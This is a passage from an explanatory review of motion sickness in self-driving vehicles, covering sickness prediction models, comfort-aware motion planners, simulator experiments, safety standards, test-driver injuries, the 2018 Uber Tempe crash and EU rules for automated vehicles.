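Kotian, Jain and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real forecast in *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators*. They predicted how sick people would get with different simulator motions, used the predictions to choose four settings, and then tested them on 20 people. The predicted final scores were 0.9 with no motion, 2.0 with a setting designed to limit conflict, and 2.8 and 3.0 with two stronger settings. As predicted, the volunteers got least sick without motion and next least with the conflict-limiting setting. The paper contradicts itself on which of the stronger settings was worse, but the difference wasn't significant. The predictions were mostly too high, and the model failed to identify many of the people who felt nothing.

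The researchers described their volunteers as highly susceptible and were puzzled that they did not get sicker than predicted. They report an average score of 49.6 on the short susceptibility questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 24.9, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 54. The figures look like percentiles, in which case the group was about average and the result is not surprising.

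Predicting how sick one new rider will get is harder than predicting sickness in a group. Researchers have tried showing people a moving scene and using their reaction to predict how carsick they would get. According to *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, sickness from the scene correlated with sickness in the car but predicted it no better than the MSSQ, which takes only a few minutes to fill in.

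### Whose motion goes into the model?

The equations use the motion of the head, but a vehicle's sensors record the vehicle's motion, which can be very different. In the slalom, passengers' heads rolled by roughly 10 degrees each way. Kotian and colleagues had head recordings for the slalom but only vehicle or simulator recordings for the other experiments they fitted. The average conflict was 1.15 m/s² in the slalom and 0.12 m/s² in the car-and-simulator data, and the typical K₁ was 2 in the slalom and 18 in the other data. These differences are partly due to the slalom's more violent motion and differences between the riders, and partly due to where the sensors were placed.

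K₁ therefore depends on where motion is measured and is not a fixed property of a person. If an engineer applied a value fitted to head motion to a vehicle's motion log, the model would predict far too little sickness. To compare two self-driving vehicles with such a model, testers would have to place the sensors in the same way in both, or estimate the head's motion with a model of the seat and body.

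Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, nevertheless built the personal model into driving software that balances a passenger's sickness against speed. They assumed that the software already had data on the passenger's two parameters and where the passenger was looking, and they used only simulated passengers.

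## How much does driving style change sickness, and what does smoother driving cost?

No good public data show whether riders in self-driving taxis get sicker than passengers of human drivers. There is better evidence that harder braking and cornering generally make passengers sicker. Driving software can be programmed to avoid such motion. In one simulator test, this cut sickness by about two thirds, but the trip took 50% longer.

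### Robotaxis and human drivers

Just Auto's *Autonomous vehicles will cause more motion sickness* reports Sivak and Schoettle's forecast, which concerns drivers who become passengers and doesn't compare software with human driving. These drivers may get sicker as passengers even if the software drives more gently than any taxi driver.

Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, measured sickness in a commercial driverless taxi. Sixteen people in Guangzhou, China, all with above-average susceptibility, each took two rides round a 15-kilometre loop. They watched documentaries for about half an hour and gave a MISC rating every minute. The ratings rose significantly during the rides, and median scores on a symptom questionnaire doubled or tripled from a low starting point. So susceptible people can get somewhat carsick in robotaxis,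 even on rides the researchers describe as smooth. The study included no human-driven rides for comparison, so it can't show whether a human driver would have caused less sickness.

Two of the same researchers later came close to making that comparison. In *Design and Validation of a Driver Guidance System*, Xie, Hu and He (2026) had human drivers take 16 passengers on half-hour loops from the same campus through the same district, again with videos and a rating every minute. A third of the 960 ratings were 4 or higher, and 6% were 6 or higher. However, the results can't serve as a human baseline for the robotaxi rides, because these passengers came from the most susceptible quarter of the population. The researchers also chose drivers with risky habits and offered a bonus for covering a long distance in comfort.

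Customer complaints suggest that robotaxis have at times driven roughly. Futurism describes internal feedback, reviewed by the news site The Information, on rides with the American robotaxi company Waymo. About 10% of riders in Phoenix and 35% in Silicon Valley complained of sudden, uncomfortable and nauseating stop-and-start driving and excessive braking. One Waymo employee wrote, "I got very carsick." The percentages include riders who disliked the braking but felt fine, so they aren't sickness rates. They also reflect the software in use at the time, and the article gives no equivalent figures for human taxi drivers.

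Sickness did not differ significantly between the Delft road and car-park rides, one driven by a human and the other by a computer. Harmankaya and colleagues programmed the automated car to copy the human drivers' accelerations, so the result fits the idea that riders react to the motion rather than to who is driving. It doesn't show how sickening a self-driving vehicle is when its software chooses the motion.

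### Calm and aggressive driving

The effect of driving style is clearer in experiments that vary it. Stronger deceleration made riders sicker in the regenerative braking experiment, and faster driving made them sicker on the Michigan test track.

The type of road can affect discomfort and sickness more than the driver does. In *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort*, Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022) had three people drive two cars over the same 26-kilometre route near Bilbao, Spain. The measures of discomfort and sickness depended strongly on the type of road, and the driver and the car raised or lowered them. On a hilly section full of bends, one driver went faster and manoeuvred more abruptly, especially sideways, than a more cautious driver. Only four passengers gave feedback, so this is mainly evidence about motion rather than sickness. Because the road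 has such a strong effect, a fair comparison needs the same route. Otherwise, a taxi that keeps to straight, flat roads could seem gentle however it drives.

Coaching human drivers has had a small effect at most. Xie and colleagues gave drivers a screen that showed praise for gentle driving and a warning when acceleration exceeded a limit. The limit started at 1.89 m/s² and fell to 0.89 m/s² as the sickness predicted by a sensory conflict model increased. Without the screen, the odds that a passenger had at least mild symptoms (MISC 2 or more) grew about 11% faster with each minute. The screen did not significantly affect higher levels of sickness, the distance covered or the motion sickness dose.

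It is unclear how the screen could have delayed mild symptoms. Xie and colleagues report that it made drivers brake and accelerate more gently as the ride went on. But in their statistical model, drivers with the screen started out slightly rougher, by 0.04 m/s², and improved by only 0.002 m/s² a minute relative to the others. Averaged over half an hour, driving was practically the same with and without the screen. Expectation is a less likely explanation because the passengers didn't know what the screen was for. With 16 pairs, the result could also be chance.

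### How a planner can take sickness into account

The motion planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Many planners compare possible trajectories by giving each one a cost and choosing the lowest. To take sickness into account, engineers can add a predicted dose or sensory conflict to the cost:

cost = w_t × travel time + w_s × predicted sickness

The weights w_t and w_s set how much time is worth losing to avoid a given amount of sickness. The planner usually applies safety limits separately, by rejecting any trajectory that would leave the road or need more grip than the tyres have, however comfortable it is.

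If a car follows the same path but goes proportionally slower everywhere, so that the trip takes 10% longer, its accelerations fall by about 17%. This is because acceleration depends on the square of the speed. The longer ride adds a little to the dose, so the dose falls by about 13% overall. (If the trip takes k times as long, the dose is multiplied by k^−1.5.) This calculation ignores time spent waiting at lights and the frequency weighting, which may differ for the slower motion.

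With this rule, a 30-minute trip with a dose of 30 could become a 33-minute trip with a dose of 26. If the weights make one unit of dose worth 30 seconds, the planner keeps the faster trip, because the slower one adds three minutes for a reduction in dose worth only two. If a unit is worth a minute, it chooses the slower trip. The right weight depends on the rider, so it can't be determined by mathematics alone.

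Several teams have tested such planners only on a computer. Htike, Papaioannou and colleagues looked for the speeds that would cause the least sickness on a given road (*Fundamentals of motion planning for mitigating motion sickness in automated vehicles*, 2021). Jain, Kumar and colleagues reported that the predicted dose fell substantially when the car could also move away from the set path (*Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness*, 2023). *Mitigating Motion Sickness with Optimization-based Motion Planning* (2023) describes other planners that weigh travel time against acceleration, and a proposal to reduce the sideways force on passengers by leaning the car into bends.

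A planner may achieve most of the benefit without a sickness model. *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (2020) compared several cost functions on a fixed path. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, a cost function based on predicted sickness worked best, but penalising acceleration did almost as well and needed far less computing. Both the driving and the sickness were simulated, so the comparison depends on the model being right.

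### Why low jerk is not enough

Penalising jerk rather than acceleration prevents lurches but has little effect on the slow motion that makes people sick. When acceleration follows a sine wave, the peak jerk is the peak acceleration multiplied by 2πf, where f is the frequency. If acceleration peaks at 1 m/s², jerk peaks at 6.3 m/s³ at 1 Hz but only 1.3 m/s³ at 0.2 Hz. A planner that minimises the square of the jerk therefore penalises the 1 Hz motion 25 times as heavily, although the 0.2 Hz motion is much more sickening.

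Limits on jerk can fail to prevent motion sickness. According to the ISO formula, half an hour of that 0.2 Hz wave would make one person in ten vomit. Yet its jerk would be within even the limits of the planner that Harmankaya and colleagues used in the car park, which allowed up to 2.3 m/s³ when acceleration was increasing and 4.1 m/s³ when it was decreasing. Jain and colleagues add that planners with fixed comfort limits tend to drive close to those limits, so discomfort may build up over a long trip.

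Minimising jerk can make low-frequency motion stronger. A car that stops from 50 km/h in seven seconds can brake at a steady 2 m/s², with a lurch at each end. To stop in the same time with as little jerk as possible, it must build up and release the braking gradually, which means braking harder in the middle, at up to 3 m/s². The stop feels smoother, but if it were the only manoeuvre, the dose would be about 10% higher than with steady braking, before any frequency weighting. Keeping the peak of the smoother stop at 2 m/s² would take about ten and a half seconds.

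This result comes from a calculation, not from rider data. Limiting jerk is still useful because passengers also dislike lurches, but a planner that limits only jerk may produce a ride that feels smooth throughout and still makes people ill after twenty minutes.

### One planner in detail

Harmankaya and colleagues write that a planner tested with people reduced motion sickness "by even 65%". The figure comes from Jain and colleagues, whose planner receives a road and chooses both the speed and how far to move from the centre of the lane. It looks 100 metres ahead, plans that stretch, moves forward and plans again. For each stretch it minimises the following cost:

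J = Σ (w_m × MSDV_i + w_t × T_i)

Here MSDV_i is the dose and T_i the travel time at step i, and w_m and w_t are their weights. The dose carries over from one stretch to the next, so the planner accounts for the sickness that has already built up. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both leaves the best trajectory unchanged. The trajectory must also stay within limits on acceleration and tyre grip. The planning problem includes no other traffic.

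The dose in this formula differs from the ISO dose in two ways. Jain and colleagues use a filter, based on Donohew and Griffin's work, that gives more weight to slow motion. They also add the longitudinal and lateral doses directly, so doses of 20 and 15 give 35 instead of 25. Their figures are suitable for comparing their own drives, but not for predicting vomiting with the ISO formula.

The new planner was compared with a reference drive in which a simulated driver, set to "aggressive", followed the centre of the lane at up to 79 km/h. The planner slowed to about 11 km/h for sharp bends, never exceeded 36 km/h and cut across the corners to make the bends wider.

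| | Reference drive | Sickness-reducing drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 16.7 km | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Average speed | 33 km/h | 22 km/h |
| Calculated dose | 72.7 | 34 |
| Riders who reached MISC 6 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average symptom score after the ride (MSAQ) | 65.6 | 37.7 |

The calculated dose fell by 53%, but most of that could have come from driving more slowly. By the rule above, taking the reference drive at two thirds of its speed would cut the dose by about 46%, to roughly 40. The planner's choice of where to slow down and how to take the bends would then account for the remaining drop from 40 to 34. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the filter. A slower version of the reference drive would have been a useful third drive in the experiment.

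Cutting corners reduced the dose and saved time. When Jain and colleagues let the car move up to 1 metre from the centre of the lane instead of 0.5 metres, the dose fell by 19% and the trip took 4% less time. Allowing 2 metres brought the reductions to 27% and 16%. Most of the dose reduction came from the first extra half metre, but in traffic even that would take the car slightly over the line, because a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.9 metres to spare on each side.

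### What the 65% means

Sixteen students and employees of Delft University of Technology took both drives in a moving simulator, at least a week apart, and half started with each drive. They answered quiz questions on a tablet, could not look outside and gave a MISC rating every 30 seconds. The average rating at the end was 65% lower with the new planner, and all 16 were less sick, even though they spent 15 more minutes in the simulator on that drive.

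It may even be an underestimate for these two drives. Seven people stopped the reference drive when they reached 6, and Jain and colleagues counted them as 6 until the end, although they would probably have got worse. The paper's conclusion gives six dropouts instead of seven and a 57% reduction in the symptom score, but the averages in the table give 43%. The error in the percentage doesn't affect the MISC result.

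The conditions make it difficult to apply the 65% to ordinary driving:

- **The road was unusually bad.** Jain and colleagues designed it to be as sickening as possible within the limits they set, so that people would react within 45 minutes.
- **The reference drive was aggressive.** They say themselves that it did not take bends much like a human driver, and they left a comparison with human-like driving for later.
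- **The simulator weakened slow motion.** It reproduced motion above about 0.2 Hz well, but delivered only about half the dose of the real movement. Slower driving stretches out each manoeuvre, so the simulator may have removed more of the sickening motion from the gentle drive than from the reference drive.
- **The riders were a narrow group.** Fifteen of the 16 were men, and their average age was 25.

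The experiment is still good evidence that a planner can make people much less sick by changing how the car moves. It doesn't show how much a self-driving taxi that already drives cautiously could improve, or whether passengers would accept the delay. A commuter making this trip both ways would lose half an hour a day. Jain and colleagues expect a smaller delay on motorways, which have fewer sickening bends and where speed limits often restrict the car's speed already. For winding roads, they suggest asking passengers to put down their screens and look ahead, rather than slowing the car.

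### Adapting to the passenger

Since riders differ in how sick they get and how much they mind a longer trip, no single pair of weights will suit everyone. The planner built by Mo and colleagues learns these preferences. It penalizes low speed, strong acceleration and predicted MISC, each with its own weight, and adds a fixed penalty for collision risk. After a series of drives, the software compares the drives in pairs, treats the one with the higher "emotion score" as the one the passenger preferred, and adjusts those three weights. In a real car, a camera or another sensor would have to estimate that score.

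They tested it with three invented passengers: one who cared only about speed, one who balanced speed against comfort, and one who reacted very badly to reaching MISC 1. Each had three levels of susceptibility, which gave nine cases. The average emotion score improved in seven of them. For the passenger who cared only about speed and had low susceptibility, the car's average speed rose from 17.3 to 18.8 m/s and the average predicted MISC from 0.24 to 0.39.

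The most informative case was a failure with the highly susceptible version of the third passenger. The planner learned to drive slightly faster, and the predicted MISC reached 1.08 on one of four test drives. A weighted sum always allows some sickness in exchange for enough speed. To keep a passenger below a certain sickness level, the planner needs a firm limit, like the one it has for leaving the road.

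Mo and colleagues also retrained the planner without the sickness term, using only speed and acceleration. The third passenger then reached MISC 1 on 2 of 12 drives, compared with 1 of 12 for the full version and none for a version with speed and sickness but no acceleration term. These differences are too small to show which terms matter. Each drive also lasted no more than a minute on a straight motorway, while real passengers usually take many minutes to get sick. The study shows that the software can learn different driving styles, but not that any of them would make a real passenger feel better.

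### Cues that leave the motion unchanged

Screens and vibrating seats could help without slowing the car, but the evidence on them is mixed. Huang, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *SimPath*, had 15 people read from a screen during a 15-minute drive on real roads, with a curtain over the window. Showing live video from the front of the car behind the text lowered their average discomfort ratings by 36% compared with a blank background. A computer-generated road that moved with the car had no significant effect and strained people's eyes more than the video did. Questionnaires after the ride showed no significant difference between the three screens, and people rested for as little as 20 minutes between rides, so some may still have felt the effects of the previous one. In the Guangzhou robotaxi, a display of the car's planned path did not significantly reduce sickness, but Xie and colleagues had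 so few riders that they could have detected only a large effect. The path appeared at the edge of the screen, where people watching a film could easily miss it, and it didn't show when the car would brake. Vibrations helped in Reuten's car test but not clearly on the sled, though riders can feel them without looking away from a film or book.

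## Is motion sickness a safety problem or only a comfort problem?

The evidence so far suggests that motion sickness is mainly a comfort problem. Carsick people do worse on some tests of reaction and coordination, but when researchers had them take over a car on a test track, their driving was not measurably worse. Sudden braking has injured people in self-driving test vehicles, but sickness comes from slower motion. The distinction between comfort and safety matters because gentler driving makes trips longer, and how much delay is acceptable depends partly on whether sickness puts people in danger.

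### What counts as harm

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

The way engineers apply the definition suggests that "damage to health" does not include an hour of nausea and headache, though read literally it could. Engineers rate the severity of each hazard from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and a hazard rated S0 needs no special safety measures under the standard. The standard's examples of the lightest injuries include muscle pain and whiplash. Nausea that passes within half an hour leaves no injury, so most engineers would presumably rate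 it S0.

ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not cover sickness caused by a motion planner that brakes and corners as its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Carsickness would fit better there, but that standard too treats harm as injury or damage to health.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires the developer to identify hazards and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A company that regards nausea itself as harmless could therefore still have to consider the risk that a nauseous passenger opens the door in traffic.

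Under all three standards, sickness matters most clearly if it leads to an injury. This might happen if a carsick person has to drive, a rider unbuckles or gets out in traffic, a rider is too frail to cope with vomiting, or people give up self-driving vehicles and go back to more dangerous human driving. Only the first has been studied directly.

### Taking over the wheel while carsick

Some cars drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on motorways. When those conditions end, the car signals the driver, who may have spent the past half hour reading and feeling ill, to take over. This can't happen in a driverless taxi because nobody takes over.

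Many people doubt they could drive safely while carsick. Metzulat and colleagues asked all 3,999 people in their survey to imagine driving with symptoms of carsickness. About 36% said they would not feel fit to drive, 25% said they would, and 40% didn't know. About 45% thought their driving would be impaired or different. About a fifth said they would avoid actions such as turning their head or looking down at the speedometer, and a driver who avoids turning their head may miss a car in the next lane. But 70% of respondents had never been carsick as adult passengers and 16% had no driving licence, so many of them were guessing.

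*How carsickness affects cognitive and driving performance* (2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 67 people did four tasks before and after a sickening ride in the front passenger seat. They searched for a target in a picture, reacted to sudden events, rotated shapes in their minds and followed a moving target by hand. After the ride, their reactions were slower, their hand-eye coordination was worse, and their mental rotation showed signs of decline. Pham Xuan and colleagues, whose Delft riders apparently supplied part of these data, add that visual search did not get significantly worse. They also note that coordination got worse as sickness increased, which tiredness after a long ride would not easily explain.

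The second experiment tested driving itself. On a test track, 33 people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The car prompted them to take over four times, each time for a different task: an emergency stop, braking to a target, a slalom at a speed of their choice and a slalom at 25 km/h. Everyone did this once while carsick and once while well, in random order. *Still fit to drive?* (2024), which reports the same participants' impressions, found that takeovers felt more critical and more demanding when people were carsick, and that most of them felt impaired. But their measured driving did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

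Several things could explain why the slower reactions in the first experiment did not lead to worse driving in the second. Taking the wheel may relieve the symptoms. People who feel unwell may also concentrate harder, which would fit their reports that the task was more demanding. Drivers on a closed track also expect to be tested and have no other traffic to watch.

The impairment may also have been too small to detect. With 33 people, each compared with themselves, an experiment can reliably find only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. At 100 km/h, reacting a tenth of a second later adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance. Such a study could easily fail to detect a delay of that size, which could still cause some crashes across millions of takeovers. The result still makes a large impairment unlikely, at least for these tasks.

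It is also unclear whether people who feel worse perform worse. In *Too Sick to Drive* (Smyth, Jennings and colleagues, 2018), a simulator study with 51 participants, the severity of people's symptoms poorly predicted how much their performance declined. Those with mild sickness were mostly indistinguishable from those with more. In a test-track study described by Pham Xuan and colleagues, people responded more slowly to a touch signal in the driving mode that made them sicker, but their individual sickness ratings did not correlate significantly with their reaction times.

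Smyth and colleagues suggest that even mild sickness may affect people's ability to take over driving. If so, asking people how ill they feel would not show whether they are fit to drive. But something else, such as fatigue or the motion itself, could have produced the same results by slowing everyone down. In that case, preventing sickness would not restore their performance.

Metzulat and colleagues expect few cases of carsickness at first, because the early systems will mostly drive on motorways, where acceleration changes little. But riders who feel sick have a reason to take over without being asked, since driving often eases the symptoms. They might then start driving when they feel worst, although they could choose a quiet moment to do it.

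### Riders who get out, and riders who can't

A passenger who is about to vomit in a driverless taxi has no driver to ask to pull over. The passenger has to find the right button or call for help, and the car may need time to find a safe place to stop. Meanwhile, the passenger might unbuckle to lean forward or open a door. No published data show whether or how often this happens.

A passenger without a seat belt can be thrown forward in a hard stop, and an opening door can injure people outside the vehicle. Futurism describes a lawsuit by a San Francisco cyclist who alleges that a Waymo stopped illegally in a bike lane and failed to warn a passenger, who then opened the door into her path. She reported injuries to her brain and spine. Nothing in that account suggests that the passenger felt sick, so it isn't evidence that carsickness leads to such injuries.

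Robotaxi operators may know more than they publish. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that they don't release statistics on sleeping customers or emergencies during rides. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. Drowsiness is a symptom of motion sickness, so a few of those passengers could have been carsick, but most were probably just tired, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

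Sickness could be more serious for someone who is frail, very young, sedated after a hospital visit or unable to sit up without help. Vomiting is a choking hazard for a person who is barely conscious, and unsteadiness after a ride could cause an older passenger to fall on the kerb. Driverless taxis may appeal to these people because many of them can't drive. But the evidence for these risks comes from general medical knowledge, not observations of riders. Carsickness experiments mostly use healthy young adults, so the lack of serious harm in them is weak evidence that more vulnerable passengers would be safe.

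### Going back to human driving

Diels and colleagues warn that people who get sick may stop using automation and so lose its benefits, which may include safety. Sickness would make travel more dangerous in this way only if self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers and sick riders switch to a less safe way of travelling.

There is good evidence that self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers, at least for one company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared crash rates in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin and found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Safe Home Alabama, 2026). According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers made the comparison fair by removing duplicate reports and events that were not real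 crashes, about a quarter of the total, and then keeping only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police.

Crashes could rise noticeably even if few people switched. Suppose self-driving vehicles have 32 crashes on trips where human drivers would have 100. If 5% of those trips went back to human drivers, the total would rise from 32 to 35.4, an increase of 11%.

Whether people would switch is much less certain. In the survey by Metzulat and colleagues, people who get carsick were no less willing than others to use automated driving. A sick rider might also take a train, which is safer than either kind of car. And slowing the vehicle to prevent sickness could lead some people who never get carsick to drive themselves, for example if a trip takes 45 minutes instead of 30.

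### Slow motion sickens, sudden motion injures

Carsickness takes minutes to build up, but a sudden stop can hurt someone in under a second. The seat belt holds the body back while the head keeps moving, which strains the neck.

A measure designed for one of these problems will largely miss the other. In the earlier example, an emergency stop at 6 m/s² raised the motion sickness dose only from 30 to about 32, but even half a second of such braking could give an unprepared passenger a sore neck. The half hour of gentle waves that produced the dose of 30 might make one passenger in ten vomit without injuring anyone.

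Sudden motion has injured test drivers, who sit in vehicles still under development and supervise the software. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records that companies had submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. According to Gizmodo's summary, *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, the records list sprains, back pain and whiplash at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Many of the injuries followed hard braking or quick changes of direction, and some of Waymo's occurred at its depots.

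SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025. *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports 16 injuries at Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox, and that collisions did not cause them. Eleven of the injuries occurred in 2025 at Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the vehicle braked for no apparent reason.

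These injuries meet the ISO 26262 definition of harm, which includes whiplash as an example. The reports don't include how many hours or miles the test drivers covered, so we can't use them to calculate how often such injuries happen. TechCrunch found that injuries increased as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the risk per mile may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The records are also a poor guide to the risk for passengers. Many of the test vehicles were ordinary cars fitted with sensors, such as Toyota Highlanders, and ran software still being tested. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the vehicle, while a passenger may ride for 15 minutes. But OSHA's records cover workers, so they would not include a paying passenger with a sore neck. They also would not normally include a test driver who felt queasy but kept working.

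### Recalls over hard braking

Sudden braking endangers people behind the vehicle as well. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Zoox after two of its Highlanders braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them and were injured. In March 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to fix their braking. 凤凰网 reports that NHTSA later closed the investigation after concluding that a software update had solved the problem.

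Some of Zoox's test drivers disagree that the problem is solved. SlashGear reports that they told TechCrunch the modified Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026 and causing more injuries. The cars could brake this way at almost any speed when the system wrongly detected something. Both accounts could be true, since an update could prevent the kind of braking that NHTSA investigated but leave other false alarms in place.

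Even justified braking can cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked for a cat. Several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other. No person was hurt, but an airbag went off. According to the article, it is hard to judge from Waymo's report whether the car should have noticed the cat sooner and stopped more gently.

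Fewer false alarms might make riders both safer and less sick, particularly if the software also brakes mildly and often for things that aren't there. This is only a reasonable guess, because none of the injury or recall reports includes sickness ratings.

### When software holds back the brakes

Developers who want a smooth ride could also create a danger if they make the software slower to brake. The best-documented case of suppressed braking is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The only person aboard was a test operator.

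The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the collision from the car's data. The first two columns of the table come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The other two are estimates from the car's recorded speeds, and they ignore the time the brakes need to build up force.

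| Time before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Distance left | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | 110 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, not in the car's path | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the path | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the path | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the path | 4 m | Impossible |

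At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a crash would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second. This pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and find another path, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn the operator when the pause began.

After the pause, if the car could still avoid the crash within those two limits, it would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe it was too late to avoid the crash, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

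Under Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds left before the crash. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at that point within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 50 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h.

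Late recognition was the bigger problem. Comfort and safety conflicted only because the software lost more than four seconds before it recognized the danger. If it had identified Herzberg as a person crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped as gently as it would at a traffic light. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

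The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed. The investigators also found that designing the system not to use emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### What the investigators and the press said about the motive

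According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it introduced the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms, which could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Such manoeuvres are a safety concern as well as a comfort concern. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The report doesn't specify how many of these followed sudden braking.

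Press accounts emphasize comfort more. Streetsblog (2018) cites Timothy Lee of the technology site Ars Technica, who said that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, making the ride safer but less comfortable. It also cites two anonymous sources at Uber, who told The Information that the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. These accounts are plausible, but they rest on a journalist's reasoning and on unnamed insiders.

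News reports also treated two separate decisions as one. Fortune (2018), describing the NTSB's preliminary findings, wrote that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The later NTSB report gives technical reasons for that decision. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The concern about false alarms applied to Uber's own software.

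The Tempe crash therefore shows that holding back emergency braking can be dangerous, but it does not show that Uber did so to spare passengers discomfort, let alone sickness. A limit on a trip's total sickness dose would create little pressure to hold back emergency braking, because one emergency stop adds so little to the dose of a typical ride. A limit on peak braking or jerk could be dangerous unless it exempted emergencies.

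Better detection can reduce the conflict. Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away. Stopping from there would have required braking at only about 2.3 m/s². Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so the result doesn't show how the software would have behaved at the speed of the Tempe crash.

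## What do tests of self-driving vehicles measure about the ride?

Public tests of self-driving vehicles mostly count crashes or check for sudden movements. US regulators collect reports of collisions, the European Union limits acceleration in vehicles whose passengers may stand, and research benchmarks award points for "comfort" if acceleration and jerk stay below fixed limits. These measures are of little use for predicting sickness. According to the ISO formula, half an hour of gently speeding up and slowing down would make one rider in ten vomit, yet this motion stays well within all of the limits described below.

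### Europe's limit for standing passengers

In the European Union, an authority has to approve the design of a fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the driving software must be able to do. One clause limits ordinary acceleration, but only for vehicles meant to carry standing or unbelted passengers, such as shuttle buses. Where no specific traffic rule applies, these vehicles must keep horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and jerk within 5 m/s³, except in an emergency.

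The acceleration limit covers braking and cornering together. A shuttle that brakes at 2 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 2.5 m/s² (the square root of 2² + 1.5²), which is slightly over the limit. The shuttle could go no faster than about 28 km/h on the 25-metre bend from the earlier example.

The clause is presumably meant to stop people falling over. It gives much less protection against sickness, because acceleration that oscillates at 0.2 Hz could peak at the full 2.4 m/s² with a jerk of only 3 m/s³. By the ISO formula, half an hour of this motion would make 24% of riders vomit. The true figure is probably lower, since the TNO experiments found that sickness grows less than proportionally with acceleration, but the ride would still be very unpleasant.

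A robotaxi whose passengers all wear seat belts does not fall under this clause. It still has to anticipate what other road users will do, so that its speed changes are stable and "low-dynamic". Smoother speed changes should also help people who get carsick, but the requirement sets no numerical limit. Under the regulation, when the vehicle stops to reduce risk, for example after a fault, the software should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

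The regulation also lists 17 kinds of event that the vehicle must record, including collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres and some lane changes. The list does not include routine braking, cornering or complaints from passengers. However, passengers must be able to ask the vehicle to stop, and the vehicle must record when it begins such a stop and, "as appropriate", the reason. If a passenger cut a ride short because of nausea, the vehicle would probably record the stop, but an investigator might not be able to tell it from one requested for another reason, such as chest pains.

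The European Commission (2026) has since changed the annex on how authorities assess these vehicles and added another.

### The new UN rules

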